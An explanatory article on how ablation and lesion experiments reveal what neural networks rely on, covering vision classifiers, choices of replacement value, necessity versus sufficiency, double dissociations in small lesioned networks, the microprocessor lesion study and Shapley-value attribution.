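# Can ablation tests show whether vision models use stored knowledge or low-level cues?

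## What an ablation test measures

An ablation test switches off part of a trained neural network and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers use it on vision models to find out what a correct answer depends on. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a banana "banana". It may have used stored knowledge of bananas, or only a yellow patch. Both routes lead to the right answer on ordinary photographs, so accuracy on them cannot show which one the model used. A model that relies on the patch goes wrong on a green banana, a black-and-white photograph or a yellow courgette. Switching off the parts that respond to bananas and measuring what the model can no longer do gives a more direct answer, but only in part. Accuracy can drop for several reasons, and most of the work in a good experiment is distinguishing between them.

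### From pixels to unseen attributes

A low-level cue is a property of the pixels, such as colour, brightness, contrast or local texture, that a model can detect without identifying the object. Semantic knowledge is information about a kind of object that the model stored during training, such as the fact that bananas are yellow or that they grow in bunches. This information may not be visible in the image.

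A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of what defines the object. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, test image classifiers on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which the type of bird correlates with a background of land or water. A classifier can do well on such pictures by using the background, but this fails when a duck is shown in a wood. Some shortcuts are also low-level cues, but the two are not the same. The yellow of a banana is a low-level cue but not a shortcut, because the colour belongs to the banana. A lake behind a duck is a shortcut, though recognising the lake may take as much processing as recognising the duck.

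The information a vision model uses ranges from low-level cues to stored knowledge, with no sharp line between them. Texture, then shape, then object category lie between raw pixels and a fact such as "bananas grow in bunches", and each step depends a little less on how one spot in the image looks and a little more on what the model learned in training. Even a crude detector that outputs "banana" for any yellow patch has stored a link between yellow and the word, but it has no way to reach the right answer once the yellow is gone. A model that recognises a banana in a line drawing has a link from shape to word, which survives the loss of colour but still depends on visible evidence. A model that correctly gives a banana's usual (canonical) colour from a grey photograph has produced information that was not in the pixels.

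The useful question about a given set of units is where their contribution lies between low-level cues and stored knowledge. Most experiments can at best set a bound on this, for example by showing that the contribution does not depend on colour.

### Classifiers, encoders and vision-language models

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. The network consists of layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The network's weights determine how each layer does this computation. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed afterward. An image classifier finally outputs one score, called a logit, for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score.

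A unit is one element of this internal activity. In a convolutional network, a small filter slides over the image and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how well the filter's pattern matches the image at each position. Researchers may treat either the whole map or a single number in it as a unit. A unit's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one category than to others. For example, a unit that responds strongly to bananas and barely to anything else is highly selective for bananas.

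Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms each token separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total that all later layers take as input.

The size of the parts removed in an ablation test matters a good deal. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted the parts of five language models with this architecture. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 parts at the level of heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 at the level of single MLP neurons. Removing 1% of the parts is therefore a very different operation at the two levels.

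A vision encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into internal representations. A classifier is an encoder with a scoring layer on top. A vision-language model takes images and text, and usually joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder's tokens pass through a small adapter and enter the language model alongside the words of the user's question. In the banana example, the language model was trained on many sentences about yellow bananas, so it may store the fact that bananas are yellow and need the encoder only to identify the fruit. Or the encoder may pass on the color directly, so that the language model has nothing to recall. Ablating the encoder and ablating the language model therefore test different hypotheses, even if the question to the model and the drop in accuracy are the same. Researchers can also ablate the image tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability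 of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work that first finds the tokens that correlate with an object and then replaces them with their average, to test whether the model needs them to identify the object.

### How the test runs

The experimenter first chooses which parts of the model to remove, usually by measuring selectivity or by using a localizer, which is a fixed set of contrasting images (faces and houses, for example) used to find units that respond more strongly to one kind. The experimenter then replaces those parts' activity with some other value while the model processes an image. The weights stay the same, and later layers compute their activity from the altered input. The experimenter runs the whole task this way and records the model's accuracy.

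That number means little without a comparison. Removing any part of a network reduces what the network can compute, so some loss is to be expected even from parts that have nothing to do with bananas. The usual remedy is a random-unit control: ablate the same number of units, chosen at random from the same layers, and measure again. Li and Subramani match their control in number and in type, so that a set with three heads and two MLP blocks faces a random set with three heads and two MLP blocks. The accuracy after random ablation minus the accuracy after targeted ablation is the selective cost, the part of the damage that goes beyond damage as such:

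$$\text{selective cost} = \text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{targeted}}$$

Li and Subramani divide this difference by the intact model's accuracy and call the result necessity. The division helps when comparing models or tasks with different starting accuracies.

An ablation can remove the wrong thing if it is applied at the wrong point in a model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined existing code meant to switch off single attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 of them. Each layer of GPT-2 small places the outputs of its twelve heads side by side and multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them. The code set a slice of the activity to zero after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. When Huang applied the ablation before the mixing, the new effects of the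 144 heads had almost no correlation with the old ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Vision transformers combine their heads with the same kind of matrix, so the same mistake is possible in image research.

Huang's corrected experiment also shows how to set up good controls. It used half of the test items to pick the five heads with the largest effect and the other half to measure that effect. If it had used the same items for both, heads that looked important by luck would have looked important again. The task was to continue a repeated list of words, and the measure was the log-probability of the right word. Removing a selected head lowered this by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a thousand random draws of five heads and 0.051 for a thousand draws from the same layers. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because the intact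 model got 99.5% of the items right, and removing a head can greatly lower its confidence without changing its answer. On arithmetic, the intact model scored 0.0%, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that the network was trained with the unit present. Whatever controls are used, switching the unit off afterwards shows only what this network relies on. Another network trained without such units might do the task just as well. Brain research has a related difficulty because patients recover. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* asks whether a damaged region still counts as necessary if the symptom lasts only until the surviving circuits have adapted, and leaves the answer to the definition of "necessary". Networks under ablation do not relearn anything,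 but other parts can compensate for the missing one within the same run, and this redundancy can hide the missing part's importance.

### What to put in the gap

Switching a unit off sounds like a single, well-defined act. But the later layers expect a number from it, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes the point that a transformer has no null value to give them. Something has to go in. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the options in a common notation. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on image $x$, let $A$ be the part under test and $A(x)$ its normal activity, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the output when the experimenter sets that part to $a$ and changes nothing else. The options differ in $a$:

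- Zero ablation: $a = 0$.
- Mean ablation: $a = \mathbb{E}\,A(X')$, the part's average activity over a dataset.
- Resample ablation: $a = A(x')$, its activity on another image $x'$, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation: $a = A(\pi(x))$, its activity on $\pi(x)$, a version of the same image that lacks the property under study.
- Optimal ablation: $a = a^*$, the constant that does the least harm, where

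$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

and the loss $L$ measures how far the altered output lies from the output of the intact model.

Zero is the easiest to program and the hardest to justify. Imagine a unit whose activity averages 4 over all images and rises to 6 for bananas. The information about bananas is in the extra 2. Mean ablation sets the unit to 4 and removes just that. Zero ablation removes the 4 too, and later layers that have always received something near 4 now receive a value they may never have met in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) states the difference in these terms: zero ablation takes away both the average and the variation around it, mean ablation only the variation. (The choice of dataset for the average is not innocent either. If every image in it shows a fruit, the average may still contain whatever marks an object as fruit.)

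Li and Janson use the terms "deletion" and "spoofing" for the two ways in which replacing a unit's activity can lower accuracy. Deletion is the loss of information about the image, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is the introduction of false information. For example, activity taken from a photograph of a fire engine may push the model towards classifying a banana as a fire engine. The replacement value may also conflict with the activity of the other units, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training, with unpredictable results. Spoofing can lower accuracy even where the original activity was of little use.

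Replacing units' values with values recorded on other images can still produce a combination that does not occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why with two units. Suppose the pairs of values they take for one category fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first unit's value from an image at the right-hand edge of the disc with the second unit's value from an image at the top edge gives a pair at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the disc even though each value is natural. This deviation is harmless if the weights of later layers cancel it. But Grant and colleagues also construct networks in which it activates pathways that ordinary inputs leave idle. The output may then seem to confirm a hypothesis that is false of how the network normally works.

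Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to address spoofing. It inserts $a^*$, the constant with the lowest expected loss. Any method that inserts a value chosen without regard to the image, whether fixed or random, has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses of the constants it might insert, and that average cannot be lower than the loss for $a^*$. So optimal ablation never overstates a part's importance more than zero, mean or resample ablation does, while it deletes just as much information about the image. The excess damage under those other methods must therefore come from spoofing. The argument does not apply to counterfactual ablation, whose replacement value depends on the image and may preserve some useful information.

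Li and Janson measured how much of the harm from ablation is due to the replacement value in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. They found the optimal replacement, $a^*$, by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. For the median component, the harm under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the harm under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the harm recorded under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement. The choice of replacement also affected how components ranked. The ranking from optimal ablation correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, while the ranking from zero ablation correlated with it at only 0.590.

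The choice between zero, mean and resample ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *Through the Looking Glass*, it changed the result by at most seven points when the experiment removed the parts that a prediction needed. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean instead of zero ablation. These results probably conflict with Li and Janson's less than they seem to. Li and Janson used a sensitive loss to measure single components, many of which matter little, so an artefact can easily exceed the real effect. Removing a large group of important parts ruins the answer whatever replaces them. Results are most doubtful for small effects and for comparisons between images, because what is nominally the same operation can be strong on one image and weak on another. For this reason, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026)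 describes zero, mean and resample ablation as doses of unknown size.

All of these figures come from language models, so the 11.1% should not be applied to an image classifier. The practical advice still applies. The random units should get the same kind of replacement as the targeted ones, and under optimal ablation each random set needs its own fitted constant. Otherwise, the control will contain more spoofing than the test.

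### Necessary, sufficient, and carrying what?

An ablation directly tests only whether a part is necessary, meaning that performance falls without it. Reports of ablation experiments often mix this claim with two others. One is that the part is sufficient, meaning that its activity is enough to produce or restore the behaviour. The other is about the content the part carries, for example the colour of bananas and not their outline.

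Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to show how much necessity and sufficiency can differ. In the banana example, suppose one unit detects yellow, another detects the curved outline, and the model outputs "banana" if either is active. Each unit is sufficient, but neither is necessary on a colour photograph, so removing one at a time would lead an experimenter to conclude that neither matters. If the model instead requires both units, each is necessary but not sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) demonstrates the difference exactly in constructed networks, where copying any single carrier's activity into another run is enough to change the output, but no single ablation shows any carrier to be necessary.

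To test whether a part is sufficient for a prediction, the experimenter starts from an image without the relevant evidence, copies in the part's activity from a banana photograph, and checks whether the prediction "banana" returns. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep the chosen parts and replace everything else, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement values. In *Through the Looking Glass*, 33% of predictions survived when everything else was set to zero, and only 3% when everything else received resampled values. Zeroing inflated the figure because it also turned off the parts that had worked against the prediction.

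It is even harder to tell what information a part carries, because activity in a network usually reflects several things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The activity inside the model reflects that the text is in English, that it concerns a landmark, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Switching off a part harms the answer if the part matters for any of these. To isolate one of them, they recommend copying in activity from a sentence that differs only in that respect, such as the same sentence about the Louvre. A photograph of a banana likewise contains a yellow region, a curve, even lighting, an object in the centre, and a fruit, and an ablation that destroys the answer does not reveal which of these the model lost.

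In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compare how much the output changes when they swap in a component's activity from a comparable prompt and when they delete that activity by setting it to zero. If the swap does more harm, they class the component as a channel for content. If deletion does more harm, the component looks more like a support that the rest of the computation needs regardless of what it carries. In GPT-2 small, the top answer to "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" was "Yahoo", but it fell to rank 95 when the first MLP block's activity was taken from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival. Standard importance scores, including zero ablation, had ranked this block between ninth and thirteenth of 24 groups on factual prompts, while the swap ranked it first. A weak ablation result therefore leaves open whether a component carries content.

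Wang and Lu apply the same idea to images. They pair a picture with a copy from which they have removed one cue, for example the background, and run the model on both. At a chosen layer they then overwrite only the positions where the cue was:

$$\tilde h = (1 - m) \odot h^{+} + m \odot h^{-}$$

Here $h^{+}$ is the layer's activity on the original picture, $h^{-}$ is its activity on the copy, and the mask $m$ is 1 at the cue's positions and 0 elsewhere ($\odot$ multiplies position by position). They divide the resulting fall in the category's score by the fall that comes from removing the cue from the picture itself. A ratio near 1 means that the overwritten positions accounted for nearly all of the cue's effect. If the ratio is near 0, the cue may still matter, because Wang and Lu report that its influence spreads to other positions in deeper layers, and that after a certain depth, replacing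 the activity at its original place no longer undoes its effect. Ablating the background region of a late layer could therefore have almost no effect even though the answer still depends on the background.

Doing more damage than a random ablation does not show what a part contains either, because some parts are important for every task. Li and Subramani compared how much a task suffers from losing its own set of heads and MLP blocks with how much it suffers from losing other tasks' sets. The average difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the sets and 5.4 with the other. Removing the sets did more harm than removing random ones on most tasks, even though the sets consisted mostly of the same MLP blocks. Single neurons were much more specific to their tasks. In Huang's study, removing the five selected heads hurt the word task more than arithmetic, but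 the advantage over random heads was uncertain (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). A second task is therefore as important a control as random units. The strongest version of this control is a double dissociation, in which two ablations produce opposite patterns of loss.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has found units in an image classifier that respond strongly to fruit, and wants to know whether they do more than register colour. In this invented example, the intact model is right 90% of the time on colour photographs of fruit. Accuracy falls to 85% when the researcher ablates random units, and to 60% when the researcher ablates the same number of fruit units. Of the 30 points lost in the second case, 5 would be lost with any damage of this size, and the other 25 are specific to the fruit units. This shows that the fruit units are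 necessary for naming fruit in colour photographs, but not yet why.

The researcher now turns the same photographs grey and repeats both ablations. After random ablation, accuracy is 76%, down from 85% on the colour images. This drop is the effect of the missing colour on a slightly damaged model and has nothing to do with the fruit units. The targeted result on grey images therefore has to be compared with the random result on grey images. Comparing it with the targeted result on colour images would mix the effect of ablating the units with the effect of removing colour.

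| Images | After random ablation | After targeted ablation | Selective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Grey, one possible result | 76% | 73% | 3 points |
| Grey, another possible result | 76% | 51% | 25 points |

If targeted ablation leaves accuracy at 73% on grey photographs, the drop has shrunk to 3 points. That is six of the 200 test images, which could well be chance. Removing the units makes little difference once the image has no colour, which suggests that they mostly carried visible colour. They may still store some knowledge, because a unit that compares the colour in the picture with a stored colour for bananas would also have no colour to compare in a grey photograph.

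If targeted ablation leaves 51% accuracy on grey images, it removes 25 points more than random ablation does, the same difference as on colour images. That is 33% of the accuracy left after random ablation, compared with 29% on colour images. The model depends on these units just as much without colour, so detecting yellow patches can't explain this loss. The result still doesn't show that the units store knowledge of fruit. A grey banana keeps its outline and smooth skin, is still lighter than the table, and may still lie in a bowl. Units that respond to any of these cues would give the same numbers. So would units that the model depends on for every object, which the researcher could check by repeating the test on photographs of tools.

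The example also depends on accuracy having room to fall. If random ablation on grey images had left accuracy at only 20%, a selective drop of 25 points would have been impossible, and we could have learned nothing about colour from a small one.

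## Lesions in systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows in advance how a large image classifier recognises a banana, so there is no known answer to check an ablation test against. But engineers know what every transistor in an old microprocessor does, and a researcher can work out what each unit does in a network with sixteen hidden units (the units between input and output). Several groups have deliberately damaged such systems to see whether the effects would have led them to the right account of how the systems work. They often call this damage a lesion, the medical word for an injury, because the method comes from the study of brain-damaged patients.

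### Double dissociation and its rivals

If a patient can no longer do one task after a stroke but does another as well as ever, the reason may only be that the lost task was harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that an injured knee can stop someone from running but not from walking, and that it would be a mistake to infer that walking does not need the knee. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes difficulty a much less likely explanation. The two patients together form a double dissociation.

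Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a well-known pair of patients with opposite reading problems. KT read all regular and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "tint". WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. A natural conclusion is that reading has two routes, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words.

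Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes this argument as an inference to the best explanation. A researcher compares the arrangements that could have produced the pattern by how probable each one is given the other evidence and how much it would explain. If the best arrangement has separate parts for the two tasks, the researcher accepts it provisionally. Critics have often treated the argument as a rule of logic and refuted it with a counterexample, but Davies replies that it is hard to find anyone who clearly claims such a rule.

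Davies lists three assumptions behind this practice: the mind consists of partly independent components, damage removes components without adding new ones, and all healthy people have the same components. The last two cause less trouble in artificial networks. A network with fixed weights cannot grow new components after an ablation, and an experimenter can make both lesions in copies of one trained network, so other networks need not have the same components. The first assumption is still needed, and it is close to what the lesions were supposed to establish.

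On Davies's account, a counterexample adds a rival explanation, and the strength of the argument depends on how good the rivals are. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives some everyday counterexamples. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Both foods go through the same digestive system, perhaps with some small chemical difference late in the process. So two tasks can share nearly all of their machinery and still dissociate completely.

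Two tasks can dissociate even if they normally use all the same parts. In another of Chater's examples, people stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can't write but can pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can't pick fruit but can write from a chair. The dissociation comes from these fallbacks and is no evidence of which parts the tasks normally use. An image model may also have fallbacks that produce dissociations like this one.

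### A reading network with no part for concrete words

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced a double dissociation in a network that he and Shallice had described two years earlier. The network pronounced written words by way of their meaning. According to Bullinaria's account of the design, 32 letter units fed 10 hidden units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning, and a second hidden layer connected these to 61 speech-sound units. Extra "clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning units and helped the network settle on a word's exact meaning. The network learned 40 words, some concrete and some abstract, and the only built-in difference between the two kinds was that concrete words had more features of meaning.

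The network mostly lost abstract words when Plaut cut connections between the letters and the first hidden layer, and mostly lost concrete words when he cut connections to the clean-up units. Patients show the same two patterns. Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. The network had no separate stores for concrete and abstract words, though a neuropsychologist with only these scores might have proposed them. Concrete words, which had richer patterns of features, relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections.

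Bullinaria disputes only what to call the result. The two places Plaut damaged do contribute differently to concrete and abstract words, but whether that makes them "modules" depends on a term that researchers define in incompatible ways. Bullinaria suggests that everyone stop using it. This seems right, and the double dissociation is still informative. It correctly showed that the two places differed in their contribution, but not that the difference concerned the number of features, which the labels "concrete" and "abstract" would have hidden.

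Plaut also found that many lesions of the same size in the same place varied in their effects when each removed a different random set of connections. Malharin and colleagues report that damage to either place could produce either deficit, although each place typically produced a different one. Single cases can therefore mislead, because anyone who picked one damaged network from each end of the range could present a double dissociation from a single lesion site.

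Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with letter units, meaning units and connections among the meaning units, but no hidden layer. They trained ten networks on 80 words, copied each one ten times, and treated the hundred copies as patients, removing between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but some copies showed the reverse at every level of damage. Damage to the connections among the meaning units hurt concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases. Their criterion is lenient because it counts any network whose output was further from the correct meaning for one kind of word than for the other, however small the gap. But neuropsychologists have also accepted patients with partial, uneven deficits as evidence.

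Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe the apparent double dissociations in their network, which had a single route and a single mechanism, as what one would expect in the tails of a bell curve. Selection makes this problem worse in clinical work because the patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known. In an ablation experiment, the experimenter can easily address it by repeating each lesion with many random sets of the same size and reporting the whole distribution. A difference between two places that holds on average across the sets is much harder to attribute to luck.

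### What happens as networks grow

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, worked with networks small enough to lesion one connection at a time. A typical one had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. Its task was to copy a string of eight bits, except that when the first four bits were all ones or all zeros it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. These are some of the strongest dissociations they found:

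| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| All weights scaled by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Lesioning the two single connections produces a double dissociation between the rule and the exceptions, but Bullinaria and Chater do not infer a separate mechanism for each. Some units and connections had no identifiable function and had a large effect on the output simply because there were so few of them.

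They also tested untrained networks with random weights. Differences between rule errors and exception errors that should arise by chance 10 times in 10,000 arose 293 times. On a different task, based on parity (whether a count is odd or even), they found fewer such differences than expected by chance. The standard significance test therefore underestimated how often chance produces these differences on the first task and overestimated it on the second. Only a comparison with damaged or untrained networks on the same task could show the actual rate.

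In 1993 Bullinaria and Chater could only argue about larger networks. They tested them later, and in his 2005 chapter Bullinaria reports that the double dissociations always dissolved into single ones as the networks became more distributed. Exceptions were still easier to lose than rule-following items, but the lesions that selectively destroyed the rule disappeared. He explains this by how much each connection contributes to an output. If $a_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to output $i$, its share of the total input to that output is

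$$C = \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k}$$

Contributions can be positive or negative and partly cancel, so a single one can be larger than the total. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, and removing one of them could change the output drastically. With 100 hidden units, very few were. Bullinaria estimates that a network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid these artefacts. Modern image networks have far more units than any of these networks, but size alone does not guarantee that contributions are spread evenly. Measuring the ratio $C$ would be a more direct check.

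The one remaining dissociation arises because regular items, which follow a common rule, push the weights in the same direction during training, so the network learns them sooner and more securely, and they withstand more damage. Frequency has the same effect. When Bullinaria presented some items 20 times as often as others, frequent exceptions became more robust than rare regular items. With the right balance between frequency and regularity, one kind of item suffered more from mild damage and the other from severe damage. Two patients at different stages of one disease could then appear to show a double dissociation, which is a concern for network models of semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge about things. Bullinaria also obtained a strong double dissociation between frequent exceptions and rare regular items by damaging a fully distributed network as a whole.

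An image classifier trained on many more photographs of dogs than of courgettes could lose the ability to recognise courgettes first, whatever the damage. Comparing two categories at one level of ablation can't rule this out. The test needs categories of similar frequency and difficulty, and several levels of damage.

### Matching the damage to the unit's job

The evidence so far suggests that lesions in small networks reveal unequal contributions and little else. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, examined the networks' internals to see how closely the damage matched what the removed units had been doing. They trained twenty networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task and set each of the sixteen hidden units to zero in turn. In the average network, about five lesions hurt performance on the exceptions more, four hurt performance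 on the rule strings more, five hurt both about equally, and two or three had no effect.

Medler and colleagues worked out what each unit in one network responded to. Three units detected the exceptional strings, and removing any of them mainly damaged performance on the exceptions. Three had no structure the researchers could interpret, and removing them had little or no effect. The other ten encoded single bits of the input, and removing nine of these harmed performance on the rule strings more than on the exceptions. Across all sixteen units, the errors after a lesion correlated closely with how sharply a unit's activity separated some strings from the rest ($R^2 = 0.78$), a measure akin to selectivity.

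That is a fairly good result for ablation, but the errors alone would have suggested nine "rule units", when those units carried individual bits and the rule was not located in any particular unit. Ablation failed more clearly on a second task, classifying logical arguments. One unit responded both to arguments with "if ... then" and to arguments with "not both ... and". Removing it ruined classification of the first kind but caused no errors on the second, so the deficit revealed only half of what the unit responded to.

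The close match between selectivity and damage may also depend on the type of unit, since it came from networks whose units respond most to a middle range of input. In the one logic network with more conventional units, whose response rises steadily with their input, the same measure barely predicted the total number of errors ($R^2 = 0.13$, not significant). That network had nine hidden units, so the result is weak evidence either way, but it gives no reason to assume that removing the most selective units from an image model would do the most damage.

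### Three games on one processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the lesion test to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were three behaviours of one animal.

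Jonas and Kording lesioned every transistor in a microprocessor in turn by forcing it to stay on. After each lesion they started each of three video games, and they counted the behaviour as lost if the chip failed to draw the first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped exactly one, and 1,565 stopped none. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the usual reasoning, some of the 186 transistors needed for only one game would be Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors.

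Jonas and Kording call the conclusion that these transistors are specific to one game "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding two bits, and no part of the chip is dedicated to Donkey Kong. If only one of the three games needs a particular operation to produce its opening frame, the transistors behind that operation will look specific to that game. They would probably no longer look specific if a fourth game that needed the same operation were tested. Each lesion correctly identified a transistor that the game needed, but it was a mistake to describe the transistor's function in terms of the behaviours that the experimenters had chosen to test.

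Selectivity was misleading in the same way. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn, and a neuroscientist might have called them brightness detectors. Jonas and Kording checked five of these against the known design, and none was directly involved in setting the brightness. Researchers running an ablation test can therefore make the same mistake twice, first when they pick units by selectivity and again when they name those units after the category on which performance falls.

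The choice of behaviour was part of the problem, because starting a game combines many different operations. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step, since lesions to the adder would then have stood out. They also accept that lesions to larger pieces, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might separate broad functions, though they would not call this understanding. A chip is a harsh test because many of its circuits have no spare copy, and a trained network may degrade more gently. But it would still be a mistake to name a part of the network after the behaviour that fails without it.

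### Lesioning many parts at once

Each of these experiments removed a single part or damaged a single site, then compared the result with the intact system. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argue that relying on single lesions is a problem. They cite the Sprague effect, seen in animals and patients, in which a second lesion restores a behaviour that the first abolished. If this can happen, losing a behaviour after one lesion does not show that the lesioned part was indispensable. A double dissociation has the same weakness, because it compares lesions made one at a time.

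Their alternative measures a part's effect in many differently damaged versions of the system and takes an average, called the Shapley value. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Imagine building the system up from nothing, adding its parts in a random order, and recording how much performance changes when part $i$ goes in. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

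$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(\text{parts before } i, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{parts before } i)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of parts and $v$ is the performance with only the listed parts working. Parts that do the same job get equal values, a part that never changes performance gets zero, and the values add up to the difference in performance between all parts working and none working.

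An invented classifier has two units, one for yellow and one for a curved outline. Its accuracy on bananas is 80 points above chance with both units, 60 with only the yellow unit, 40 with only the curve unit, and 0 with neither. Removing the yellow unit from the intact model lowers accuracy by 40 points and removing the curve unit lowers it by 20, which leaves 20 of the 80 points unassigned. A unit's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds across the two orders in which the units can be added. The yellow unit adds 60 points if it goes in first and 40 if it goes in second, so its value is 50. The curve unit adds 40 or 20, so its value is 30. Together, the two values account for all 80 points.

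The table adds Heimersheim and Nanda's two logic-gate cases, in which either unit is enough or both are necessary.

| Invented case | Cost of removing yellow / curve alone | Shapley value of yellow / curve |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit helps (60 and 40 alone, 80 together) | 40 / 20 | 50 / 30 |
| Either unit is enough (80 alone, 80 together) | 0 / 0 | 40 / 40 |
| Both are necessary (0 alone, 80 together) | 80 / 80 | 40 / 40 |

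When either of two units is enough, the Shapley value credits both, which removing one unit at a time cannot do. But it gives the same result when both units are necessary, although the two models work in opposite ways. Because the Shapley value is an average, it shows how much credit each unit gets but not how the units combine. To find that out, a researcher has to examine the pairs of units, as Fakhar and Hilgetag also did.

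In one study, researchers evolved a small network to play Space Invaders from 12 numbers that summarised two frames of the screen. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, so it had learned something but played badly. Removing neurons one at a time suggested that two input neurons were the important ones. Removing neuron 0, along with all 11 of its connections, made almost no difference. Yet when the researchers cut connections one at a time, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage.

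The averages over many lesions suggest why losing a connection can be worse than losing the neuron together with that connection. Neuron 0 ranked first in these averages, mainly because of its connection back to itself. An input neuron had a negative value because of the harm it did through its connection to neuron 0. Removing neuron 0 therefore removes both a useful influence and a harmful one, and the two effects may roughly cancel. Fakhar and Hilgetag then studied the mechanism and found the most critical contributions in connections by which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other, which is consistent with this explanation. They also found a handful of pairs in which a second lesion restored what the first had disrupted.

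This is a weaker calibration than the microprocessor, however, because the network's wiring is known but the correct importance of each part is not. The Shapley value is one reasonable way to divide credit among the parts, whereas a single lesion shows what happens when the intact system loses one of them. If parts are added in random order, half of the others are missing on average when a given part goes in. Its Shapley value therefore depends heavily on how it behaves in badly damaged networks. In a vision model, the later layers of such networks would receive very unusual activity. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional part. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders instead of trying them all, and warn that other systems may need more.

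In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, now including Kording, extended the method to contributions that change over time. They concluded that a unit's activity may not reflect its contribution to behaviour, because the rest of the network transforms that activity.

### The inferences that survive

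Lesions best support the claim that a system needs a part. If a lesion reliably stops a game from starting, the processor as built needs that transistor to work in order to start that game, and later findings about adders do not change this. But neuron 0 shows that a part can matter a great deal even when removing it alone has almost no effect. A small drop in performance after ablating some units of an image model is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use them.

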